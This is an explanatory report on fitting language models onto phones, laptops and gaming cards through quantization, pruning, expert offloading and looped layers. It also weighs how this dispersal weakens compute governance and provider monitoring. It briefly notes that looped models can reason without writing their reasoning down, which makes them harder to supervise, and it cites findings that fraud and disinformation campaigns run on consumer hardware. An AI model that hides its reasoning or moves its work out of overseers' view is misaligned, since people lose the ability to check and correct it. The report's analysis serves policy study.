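# Running many small AI models on consumer devices instead of in data centers

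## What it takes to run an AI model, and why most of it happens in data centers

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text, and the most capable of them run in data centers, buildings that each hold thousands of specialized chips. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude on a phone, the phone usually does little more than send the question and display the reply. Smaller models can run entirely on a consumer device, meaning a phone, laptop, desktop computer or gaming graphics card that an individual buys, without an internet connection. How much of the data centers' work these devices could take over depends primarily on engineering, especially on memory. It also matters for policy, because models are much easier to count and control when they run in a few large buildings than when they run in millions of homes.

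### Weights, tokens and the two phases of inference

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. During inference, a chip combines the input with the weights, one layer of the model at a time. This is only fast enough to be useful if the weights are in fast memory close to the chip, and that requirement causes most of the difficulty of running models on consumer devices.

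A model takes in and produces text as tokens, pieces that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Inference on a prompt has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The chip stores intermediate results for each token already processed so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. This store is called the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result it holds), and in most designs it grows with every token of the conversation.

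Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that during decode for a single user, the chip uses each weight it loads for only one token, and its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for the next load. The speed of an answer then depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can read from its memory.

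Where a model can run also depends on who holds its weights. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their best models on machines they own or rent, and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Apart from the models that manufacturers build into their own phones and computers, AI on consumer devices depends on open weights.

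### How much memory a model needs

Eight bits make a byte, which gives a simple rule for the size of a model:

gigabytes of weights = billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common release format, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, at some risk to quality. At 4 bits per weight, the same model's weights take up 13.5 GB. The KV cache needs memory in addition to the weights.

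Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model of this size released in August 2026 by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, needs more memory than the rule gives. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Each of those 16 stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each, so the whole model's cache takes about 64 kilobytes per token. A chat of 10,000 tokens therefore adds less than 1 GB, but at the model's full native length of 262,144 tokens the cache reaches about 17 GB, more than the 4-bit weights. Compressed files also tend to keep some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision, and the software needs working space. *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, recommends planning for 17 to 19 GB of memory at 4 bits, a quarter to two-fifths more than the rule gives.

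Few devices have that much. TrendForce (2026), a memory-market research firm, projected an average of 8.5 GB per smartphone for 2026, with 12 GB becoming the norm in expensive models and about 4 GB in the cheapest. Memory has become costly, and laptop makers are economizing too. According to Tom's Guide's *RAMageddon is finally coming for your smartphones and laptops*, TrendForce expected new high-end laptops to have 16 GB and the rest around 8 GB. Gaming cards vary more. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 GB for the company's top gaming card, far more than most players have. Tom's Hardware's *16GB GPUs and 8-core CPUs officially become the most popular configs* reported that in the July 2026 hardware survey of Steam, the online game store, 16 GB was the most common amount of graphics memory, at 25.9% of users, with 8 GB just behind.

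| Device | Memory | 27B model at 16 bits (54 GB) | 27B model at 4 bits (13.5 GB; 17–19 GB in practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smartphone, 2026 | 8.5 GB | No | No |
| New mid-range or budget laptop | About 8 GB | No | No |
| New high-end laptop | 16 GB | No | On paper only |
| Commonest gaming card on Steam | 16 GB | No | Only with help from the computer's main memory |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | No | Yes |

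Models are harder to fit on phones and laptops than the table suggests, because these devices' memory also has to hold the operating system and other running programs. At 4 bits per parameter, each gigabyte holds two billion parameters, so a phone that could spare 4 GB could hold a model of at most 8 billion parameters. Some consumer machines go far beyond the table. *Intelligence Per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, points to laptops with 128 GB of memory that can run models approaching 200 billion parameters, but these laptops are not a good guide to what most people own.

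In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights a token uses are called active parameters. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, describes a recent example, Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab with 975 billion parameters. Each token passes through 6 of the 256 selectable experts in a layer, plus 2 that are always on, and so uses only 41 billion parameters, about 4.2% of the total. This greatly reduces the computing and reading per token but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be readily available. By the footprint rule, Inkling at 4 bits still needs almost 490 GB. Whether a model fits on a device therefore depends on its total parameters, while its speed there depends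 largely on its active parameters.

### Why serving gathers in data centers

The largest open-weight models are too large for any single device in the table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses Kimi K2.6 as an example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The model has a trillion parameters and takes 500 GB at 4 bits, which sixteen RTX 5090s would barely hold. Data centers run such models on systems like Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with 13.4 terabytes of memory in total. The chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token, so they need links far faster than a home internet connection. The weights of Kimi K2.6 fill less than 4% of the rack's memory, which leaves room for the KV caches of many users, at under 300 MB each for the 8,000-token prompts in Epoch AI's example. During decode, one reading of the weights can serve everyone whose request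 is in progress, which is called batching. Epoch AI calculates that the rack's total output keeps rising until about 870 people share it. Someone running the same model at home would have to buy the same 500 GB of memory for one user, and it would sit idle for most of the day.

### The dispersal argument

If the best models need racks like these, the supply of racks limits how many copies of them can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that limit from the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers should ship from 2025 through 2027. It calculates how many data-center chips that memory could equip, then multiplies by the number of AI agents (continuously running sessions of a model) that each chip can run at once. For frontier models, the most capable of their day, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the result of this research as 33 to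 171 million simultaneous agents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the estimate is about 1.9 billion, at least eleven times as many on the same hardware. These estimates cover only memory for data-center chips, so they exclude phones, laptops and gaming cards.

Concentrating hardware in data centers also makes AI easier for governments and companies to monitor and restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for governing AI through its computing power. Large AI systems need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a state can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data or a trained model. Their capacity is easy to measure, and very few firms can make them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*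 (Rahman, 2026) is about training, but its point about physical detection also applies to inference. A frontier-scale data center uses too much power and land to hide from grid monitoring and satellite images. The company that runs the model there can also see what its customers ask for and can cut them off.

Sastry and colleagues conceded that governing computing power would work less well for small deployments, especially once the weights are public. They also acknowledged that individual copies of a model need relatively little computing power, that the computers running them are extremely hard to find, and that developers can often compress large models to run on a wider range of hardware. They recommended leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, partly to protect privacy. They were reassured by their expectation that, although plenty of inference would run on smartphone chips,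 those chips would not suit the most powerful models, which need many processors with fast connections.

The dispersal argument starts from the suspicion that this reassurance is weakening. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, writes that compressing models to run on consumer hardware changes both where regulators can exert control and where threats arise. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the point of use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in production at major providers. But the ratings assume a commercial provider, and Ansari treats models on people's own machines as a gap in their coverage. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that abilities once limited to frontier systems have already spread to models that run on consumer devices, while policy still focuses mainly on large amounts of computing. Dispersal would undermine few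 existing rules about inference, because few exist. The thresholds that Ansari reviews, in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the emerging British regime, all concern the computing used in training. But dispersal could reduce what companies can see and refuse today, and make it harder for governments to impose requirements they might want later.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare today's data centers to the mainframes of the 1960s, which many users shared. They expect part of the work to move to personal devices, as part of the mainframes' work moved to personal computers. They say personal computers never outperformed mainframes but became efficient enough to meet their owners' needs on the power available at a desk. The analogy is suggestive, but it only covers work that a weaker machine can handle, and the researchers would leave the hardest tasks in the data center.

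Hopeful or worried, the argument bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The models are good enough. What fits on a phone, laptop or gaming card can do a large part of what people now send to a data center.
2. The devices are fast and cheap enough. A model that fits may still write too slowly to be useful, drain the battery, or cost more in electricity than the same tokens would cost from a provider.
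3. Devices can be pooled, so that machines in different homes together run a model too large for any one of them, over ordinary internet connections.
4. There are enough devices. Their combined capacity, after subtracting the hours when they are off or their owners need them, is large beside that of the data centers.
5. Numbers make up for quality: a great many copies of a weaker model can do the work of fewer copies of a stronger one.
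6. Dispersal hides the activity. Nobody who could watch or stop the same work in a data center can do so once it runs on scattered private machines.

Not every version of the argument needs all six claims. Pooling and numbers matter most if the first claim fails, because they are two ways around the weakness of small models. The loss of oversight can also matter regardless of the limit on copies. Puri simulated the computing that various harmful campaigns would take, including disinformation botnets, sexual extortion and voice-cloning fraud, and found that nearly all of them would run easily on consumer-grade hardware. A fraudster with one gaming computer needs only an adequate model, tolerable speed and no provider watching, so the world's total stock of devices doesn't matter. A population of AI agents large enough to rival the one in data centers would be much harder to achieve. It would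 also require the fourth claim to hold and, for any work beyond a small model's reach, the third or the fifth.

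## How models are shrunk to fit a laptop, phone or gaming card

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, while most phones, laptops and gaming cards have 16 GB of memory or less. Developers have four main ways to make a large model fit. They can store each weight in fewer bits, cut out part of the network and retrain the rest, keep seldom-used weights on slower storage, or run the same layers several times so that the device stores fewer of them. Of these methods, only the use of slower storage leaves the model unchanged.

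### Rounding the weights

To quantize a model, the software divides the weights into groups and stores one precise number, called the scale, for each group. It stores each weight as a small whole number. To use a weight, the chip multiplies that whole number by its group's scale.

Suppose a group contains the four weights 0.42, −0.17, 0.06 and −0.70. Four bits can distinguish sixteen levels, and a simple scheme uses the fifteen whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is set so that the largest weight, ignoring sign, becomes 7 or −7, which here gives 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by 0.10 and rounding gives 4, −2, 1 and −7. The chip multiplies these by 0.10 to get 0.40, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.70, so no weight changes by more than 0.04. The errors are larger with ternary storage, which allows only −1, 0 and +1, and with 1-bit storage, which allows only −1 and +1. In those two rows of the table,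 the scale is the average size of the weights that do not become zero.

| Storage | Scale | Restored weights | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.10 | 0.40, −0.20, 0.10, −0.70 | 0.04 |
| Ternary | 0.56 | 0.56, 0, 0, −0.56 | 0.17 |
| 1-bit | 0.34 | 0.34, −0.34, 0.34, −0.34 | 0.36 |

The groups have to be fairly small because of outliers. If the last weight were −7.0 instead of −0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. With separate scales, an outlier makes rounding less accurate only in its own group. But each scale takes up memory. One 16-bit scale for 128 weights adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight.

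Some makers of compressed model files estimate each layer's importance to decide which layers to keep at higher precision, as *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) describes.

Rounding a model's weights is simplest after training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The first Inkling came out in 16-bit and 4-bit versions, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes the 4-bit version as well calibrated. Calibration generally means running sample text through the model and choosing the scales that change its output least. But a model rounded this way was not trained to work with rounded weights, and the errors in one layer carry into the next.

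Developers can instead do the rounding during training. In the usual method, the software keeps a precise copy of every weight, makes each prediction with rounded versions, and uses the error to correct the precise copies. The weights gradually settle on values that work well when rounded. *TernaryLM* (2026) tracked this change in a model with ternary weights. The weights started in roughly a bell curve, and by the fifteenth pass through the training data they had gathered tightly around the three permitted values.

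Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, applies the same idea at 4 bits. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the lab trained and runs most of the weights in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia, and uses an 8-bit format for the last four layers. The model has 26.4 billion parameters and takes up about 20 GB, or roughly 6 bits per parameter overall. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, points out that the weights aren't converted after training, so nothing is lost that way. The same model might still have turned out better if trained at 16 bits.

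### Ternary and 1-bit weights

PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, compresses models to well below 4 bits per weight. Its Bonsai 27B, released in July 2026, is a compressed form of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) lists the ternary version at 5.9 GB (1.71 bits per weight) and the 1-bit version at 3.9 GB (1.125 bits per weight).

The fractions come from the scales and from the number of permitted values. A choice between two values takes one bit, and a choice among three takes log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Adding 0.125 bits for the scale gives 1.125 and 1.71 bits.

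Files use slightly more bits per weight than the ternary figure. Five ternary weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte, so the usual packing takes 1.6 bits per weight. A group of 128 weights then needs 25.6 bytes, which rounds up to 26, or 1.625 bits per weight. Adding the scale gives 1.75 bits, the figure that KIberblick's *Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a German news report, gives for the model's successor.

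Better packing can still save a little without changing any weight, but any large further reduction will have to discard information. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 ternary models and found that zeros made up as much as 51.5% of the weights. Their format uses one bit to record whether a weight is zero and, if it is not, a second bit for its sign. This averages 2 − z bits per weight, where z is the share of zeros, or 1.485 bits for the model with the most zeros. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model would save less than half a gigabyte over the usual packing.

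PrismML tested both versions of Bonsai 27B against the 16-bit original on 15 benchmarks:

| Category | Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | Ternary, 5.9 GB | 1-bit, 3.9 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Agents and tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
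| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

PrismML says the ternary and 1-bit versions keep 95% and 90% of the original's performance, and that tool use stays within a few points. The tool-use claim is fair for the ternary version, which lost 6 points, but the 1-bit version lost 14. In math, the 1-bit version scored only 3.6 points below the original, but the points lost to mistakes rose from 4.7 to 8.3.

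The extra loss at 1 bit is consistent with *TernaryLM*, which found that removing zero as a possible weight value severely damaged its own model's quality. A 1-bit format cannot set a weight to zero, so it gives every negligible weight the same magnitude as the others in its group.

The 1-bit version exists because apps on phones can use so little memory. PrismML says that an app on a 12 GB iPhone can use about 6 GB, which has to hold the KV cache and working data along with the model. The ternary version would nearly fill that. The 1-bit version fits on an iPhone 17 Pro with about 2 GB to spare. If its cache grows as fast as that of the closely related Qwen3.8-27B, about 64 kilobytes per token, there is room for roughly 30,000 tokens of conversation. That is a little over a tenth of what the model can handle on a larger machine.

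### What the benchmarks miss

In September 2026 the company released Bonsai 2, a ternary version of Qwen3.8-27B that is also 5.9 GB. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported that it kept 98.2% of the original's benchmark performance and called it practically "lossless". But good models already get almost everything right on several of the tests, so those tests can't show much about what compression has damaged. In math, which included the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, the original averaged 97.06 and Bonsai 2 averaged 96.57.

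Two months later the company published much worse figures for the same model, alongside those of its replacement. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* used seven tests, mostly of coding and of work that takes many steps. The largest differences were these:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B, 16-bit | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
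| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |

Averaged over all seven tests, Bonsai 2 kept about 75% of the original's score, not 98%. Saturation probably explains only part of the difference, because the original's 93.2 on AppWorld is also close to saturated and Bonsai 2 still lost almost half of it. Task length seems to matter more. PrismML itself says that small errors compound over successive tool calls. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 98% per step, a drop that would look trivial on a test of single questions, it does so in only 13%.

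Bonsai 2.5 recovered most of the loss without getting bigger, reaching about 95% of the original model's average score. Much of Bonsai 2's loss was therefore avoidable, even with ternary weights. The company says it worked on long sequences of tool calls and on reducing the earlier model's overthinking and repetition. However, the developer reported these results itself, on the kind of task it had set out to improve.

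Independent tests are scarce and small. *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) compared Bonsai 2 with an ordinary 4-bit version of the same model on 47 requests that an AI agent had to sort by choosing a tool, a mode and a scope (roughly, whether the message referred back to earlier conversation). The 4-bit version got all three right for 19 requests and Bonsai 2 for 12. The two tied on the tool, and Bonsai 2 did slightly better on the mode, but it got the scope right for only 18 requests, compared with 28 for the 4-bit version. Bartlett argues that an average of 98% can easily hide a narrow failure like this. The test is too small to show how common such failures are, and it ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning turned off, whereas PrismML's September tests had it on.

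Bartlett used a 7.2 GB file, which is about the size of two full bits per weight plus the scale. With 8,000 tokens of context, the model needed around 8.5 GB of graphics memory, so even a ternary 27B model is a tight fit on an 8 GB card.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parts of a network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are the natural parts to remove because they hold most of the weights. Removing experts reduces the memory the model needs but barely changes the computation per token.

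The remaining weights usually need retraining, because training had adjusted them to work with the missing ones. In an extreme example, the developer tbmod made *Inkling-mini-nvfp4*, a small file for testing software, by cutting the first Inkling to 12 of its 66 layers and 16 of the 256 experts per layer, without any retraining. The model produces gibberish, as tbmod warns in its description. Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia cut much less from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to make long answers cheaper to serve. They used an automated search that could remove more experts from some layers than from others, and ended up with 88 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the pruned model would still need 44 GB of memory, more than any gaming card in the previous section's table has.

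Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest form, the student learns from text the teacher has written. If developers have the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. When a teacher completes "The capital of Australia is", the text contains only "Canberra", but the probabilities may also show that "Sydney" was the second most likely answer and that "banana" was very unlikely. The student still has fewer weights than the teacher, so it can't reproduce everything the teacher can do.

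Inkling 2 Mini combines the two methods. Constantin reports that the lab removed two-thirds of the model's experts partway through training, then retrained it on one trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, which summarizes the model's documentation, each token now passes through 8 of 128 experts. If 128 is the number left after the cut, there were about 384 before it. The lab still recommends a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a graphics card with 32 GB, far more than most people have.

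### Leaving experts on slower storage

A mixture-of-experts model does not need all its experts in the fastest memory at once. At each layer, a small component called the router picks the experts for the current token. The software then copies any that are not already in fast memory from the computer's main memory or its solid-state drive (SSD). This is called offloading. It does not change the model's answers, but it makes them slower, and the main difficulty is to avoid waiting for the copies.

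One remedy is to predict which experts the model will need and load them in advance. *edge0* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, describes how a company called Edge0 did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and at 4 bits the experts take up about 310 MB per layer, or over 12 GB in total. Edge0's software keeps them on the SSD and fetches the ones it predicts the router will choose, using about 3 GB of active memory.

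In November 2026 the company released a much larger model, Edge0-145B, designed from the start for offloading. According to Edge0 (2026), only about 10 billion of the model's 145 billion parameters take part in each step. The experts in each group of 64 share two large matrices, and each expert adds only a small set of its own weights, so the software has much less to store and move. The most frequently used experts stay in graphics memory. Main memory holds a library of experts of about 40 GB, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on the SSD until the model needs it. The processor and the graphics chip share the calculations.

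The headline count of 145 billion parameters is a little misleading. At 4 bits per weight, 40 GB holds only about 80 billion parameters, so a large share of the 145 billion is probably vocabulary data, and the model needs only a little of that data at a time.

Edge0 reports a peak of 29 GB of memory on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro. That is hard to reconcile with a 40 GB library in main memory, especially as a MacBook's processor and graphics chip share memory. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) notes that the company does not specify the laptop it tested, though it mentions one with 48 GB as an example, and that most of the benchmark results come from the company itself. Until someone else measures it, the 29 GB figure is best read as the company's claim about a well-equipped machine.

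Others have applied offloading to models not designed for it. carloslfu's *slotstream* runs a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model, which takes up 104 GB in its 4-bit version, on Macs with a fraction of that memory. In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) streamed a 150-billion-parameter model from the SSD of an ordinary laptop with no usable graphics chip. The SSD spent less than 11 seconds delivering data while the model wrote 200 tokens, so a faster SSD could not have saved more time than that.

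Apple has already brought the idea to ordinary customers. Its larger on-device model uses 1 to 4 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed from outside what a Mac read from storage, and describes a model that stays in flash storage and activates a few experts for each prompt. Choosing experts once per prompt instead of once per token requires much less copying, but the model can't switch experts in the middle of an answer.

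### Running the same layers again

To pass each token through 48 layers, a device running an ordinary model has to store 48 layers in memory. A looped model needs fewer because it runs some layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six. According to Constantin, the first and last blocks run once for each token and the two middle blocks run three times, so every token passes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers. Each pass starts from the result of the previous one and can take the calculation further.

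Aleinikov (2026) explains in *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* that reusing parameters saves memory but not computation. The model has 3.4 billion active parameters, but it uses some of them three times, so each token takes as much computation as it would with 5.4 billion.

The lab also tried a version without loops. Constantin reports that, in the lab's own tests, this version cost 7.5% less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computing at run time to match the looped model. Looping is therefore an attractive trade for a model that people run themselves, because the developer pays for training once, while the owner's device does the computing for every answer.

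Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) provides an outside comparison with Qwen3.8-27B. Inkling 2 Mini matched Qwen3.8-27B's overall score with roughly 2.8 times less computing, despite writing about 38% more tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loops, and much of the saving probably comes from Inkling 2 Mini's mixture of experts, since Qwen3.8-27B uses all its weights for every token.

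Loops do not help a model store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters on a test of how many facts they could memorize. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether they made one pass or four. A fact such as a person's birthplace has to be stored in the weights, and reusing the weights adds no room for it. Loops do help with reasoning, because each step depends on the result of the last, and another pass gives the model another step.

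*Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found the same split in models of about 200 million parameters. Looping improved their math but did little for commonsense questions that depend on world knowledge. Those models were tiny by current standards, but Thinking Machines saw a similar pattern in a research model with an adjustable number of loops. More loops improved its results on long texts but not on tests of factual knowledge. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. The lab warns that looping also lets a model reason longer without writing its reasoning down, which makes the model harder to supervise. In the lab's tests, the written reasoning became shorter but remained readable.

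The figure of 2 bits per parameter also suggests a limit for quantization. A file can't hold more information than it has bits, and the 1-bit Bonsai has only 1.125 bits per weight. If the original model stored a full 2 bits of facts per parameter, compressing it that far would have to destroy some of them. Real models may store much less, so quantization may not have reached this limit yet. Bonsai's drop from 83.1 to 73.4 in knowledge and science is consistent with a loss of facts, but those tests also measure reasoning.

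A small model can look facts up instead of storing them. Thinking Machines says Inkling 2 Mini uses search and other tools to make up for its gaps, and reports that it leads open-weight models of similar size on web-browsing tests. But a model that depends on web search needs an internet connection, and the search provider can see its queries.

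## How capable the models that fit on consumer devices are

Compression at best preserves a model's abilities, and the models that fit on consumer devices are well behind the frontier even before they are compressed. This gap is easiest to express as a capability lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a given score and a small model matching it. If the lag is short, a gaming computer will soon be able to run models that do most of what the best AI can do today.

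### A lag of 6 to 12 months in 2025

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many months models that fit entirely on one top gaming card lag behind frontier models. It assumed 4-bit weights, 8,000 tokens of text and about 2 GB of working space, which allowed up to 28 billion parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. It then fitted one straight line to the best small open-weight models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores. The average lag is the typical distance in months between the two lines.

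| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions at graduate level | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between the answers of two models | 12.4 months |

On the composite index, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 in December 2024, and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 53 in July 2025. The four results are not fully independent, because the composite index then included both sets of multiple-choice questions.

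Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Consistent with this, the lag was longest when measured by users' votes, which are harder to prepare for than a published list of questions. However, small models were gaining about 125 points a year in those votes while frontier models gained 80, so that gap was closing.

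The method also favors small models because their size limit rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the RTX 5090 came out, so part of their progress came from assuming a card with more memory. Most gamers own cards with much less. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a 16 GB card has room for only about 12.5 billion parameters. Smaller models may perform only modestly worse, at least on short questions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 77 on MMLU-Pro and 60 on GPQA-Diamond, while the 32-billion version released the same day scored 79.8 and 66.8.

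### The lag in 2026

Epoch AI also maintains a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI published its scores up to August 2026, and they make it possible to match small models with the frontier models that had reached about the same level earlier:

| Small model | Released | Score | Frontier model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 11 months |
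| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | 15 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (144.6) | 12 months |

These lags are longer than most of those from 2025, but the scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score runs from 142.1 to 148.1, which would put its lag between 8 and 16 months.

Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company behind the composite index, reported more favorable results in April 2026. Small models answering without step-by-step reasoning had caught up with the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year before. *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*, HyperAI Super Neural's summary of the findings, puts Gemma 4 31B level with OpenAI's GPT-5 at its low effort setting. GPT-5 was then eight months old, so Gemma 4 31B was at least eight months behind the frontier,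 and probably more, because GPT-5 on low effort was not the best model available when it came out.

The comparison changed again in October, when the company replaced most of its tests. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), 60% of version 5 of the index is based on private questions or unpublished answers. All the scores below come from version 5 and its minor updates.

| Model | Total parameters | Index v5 |
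|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Not public | 65 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Not public | 28 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus a lookup table | 25 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 20 |
| Median open-weight model of 4 to 40 billion | | 11 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B came out in December 2026. According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a Chinese news report, it has the highest score of any model under 150 billion parameters. Qwen lists the release at 57 billion parameters, not the 35 billion in its name. Much of the difference is a table of text patterns, which the software can leave on the SSD and read a few rows at a time. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B* lists the remaining weights at 17 to 19 GB at 3 bits. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) reports running the model on a gaming card with only 12 GB of memory.

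Scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared. When version 4.0 was introduced, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. With version 5, Qwen3.8-27B fell from 52 to 20 and Inkling-Small, an older model from Thinking Machines, fell from 40 to 13, though neither model had become worse. For this reason, Raschka records the date of every score in his collection.

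The new version did not lower every model's score by the same proportion. In August, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) called the model astonishing because it scored one point below open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The leader at the time, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On version 5, in October, Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 and the leader scored 58. Larger open-weight models also lost ground, as the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Harder tests spread the models out, and private tests are harder to tune for, but the scores do not show how much each contributed to the wider gaps.

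A frontier model would have scored 20 roughly at the end of 2025, six to nine months before Qwen3.8-27B reached that level. The table has no scores from the time when the frontier stood at 20, so this date is estimated from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In August, the three models within a point of Qwen3.8-27B were GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They score between 152.0 and 156.2 on that index, a range the frontier crossed between November 2025 and February 2026. Inkling-Small's scores are consistent with this estimate. It has 13 on version 5 and 150.2 on Epoch AI's index, which the frontier reached between August and October 2025, so a 20 should have come a little later. If the older tests overstated Qwen3.8-27B's ability, the true date is earlier and the lag longer.

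The estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about 6 to 16 months. This range is too wide to show whether the lag has grown since 2025, but it gives little sign that small models are catching up.

### The densing law

Small models can keep pace at a fixed size only if each parameter does more than it used to. Xiao, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how fast this is happening. They trained a series of very small reference models with one recipe and fitted two curves to them. One describes how a model's prediction error falls as parameters and training data increase, and the other how benchmark scores rise as the error falls. Reading the curves backwards converts any model's score into an effective size, the number of parameters that the reference recipe would need to reach the same score. Then:

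density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 10-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.5. The record density among open models released in 2023 and 2024 doubled slightly more often than every three and a half months.

If the trend continues, a 27-billion-parameter model running on a gaming card could match the 594-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Small early in 2028. That reduction in size takes about four and a half halvings, or roughly 15 months. This estimate assumes that a single score captures what a model can do, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

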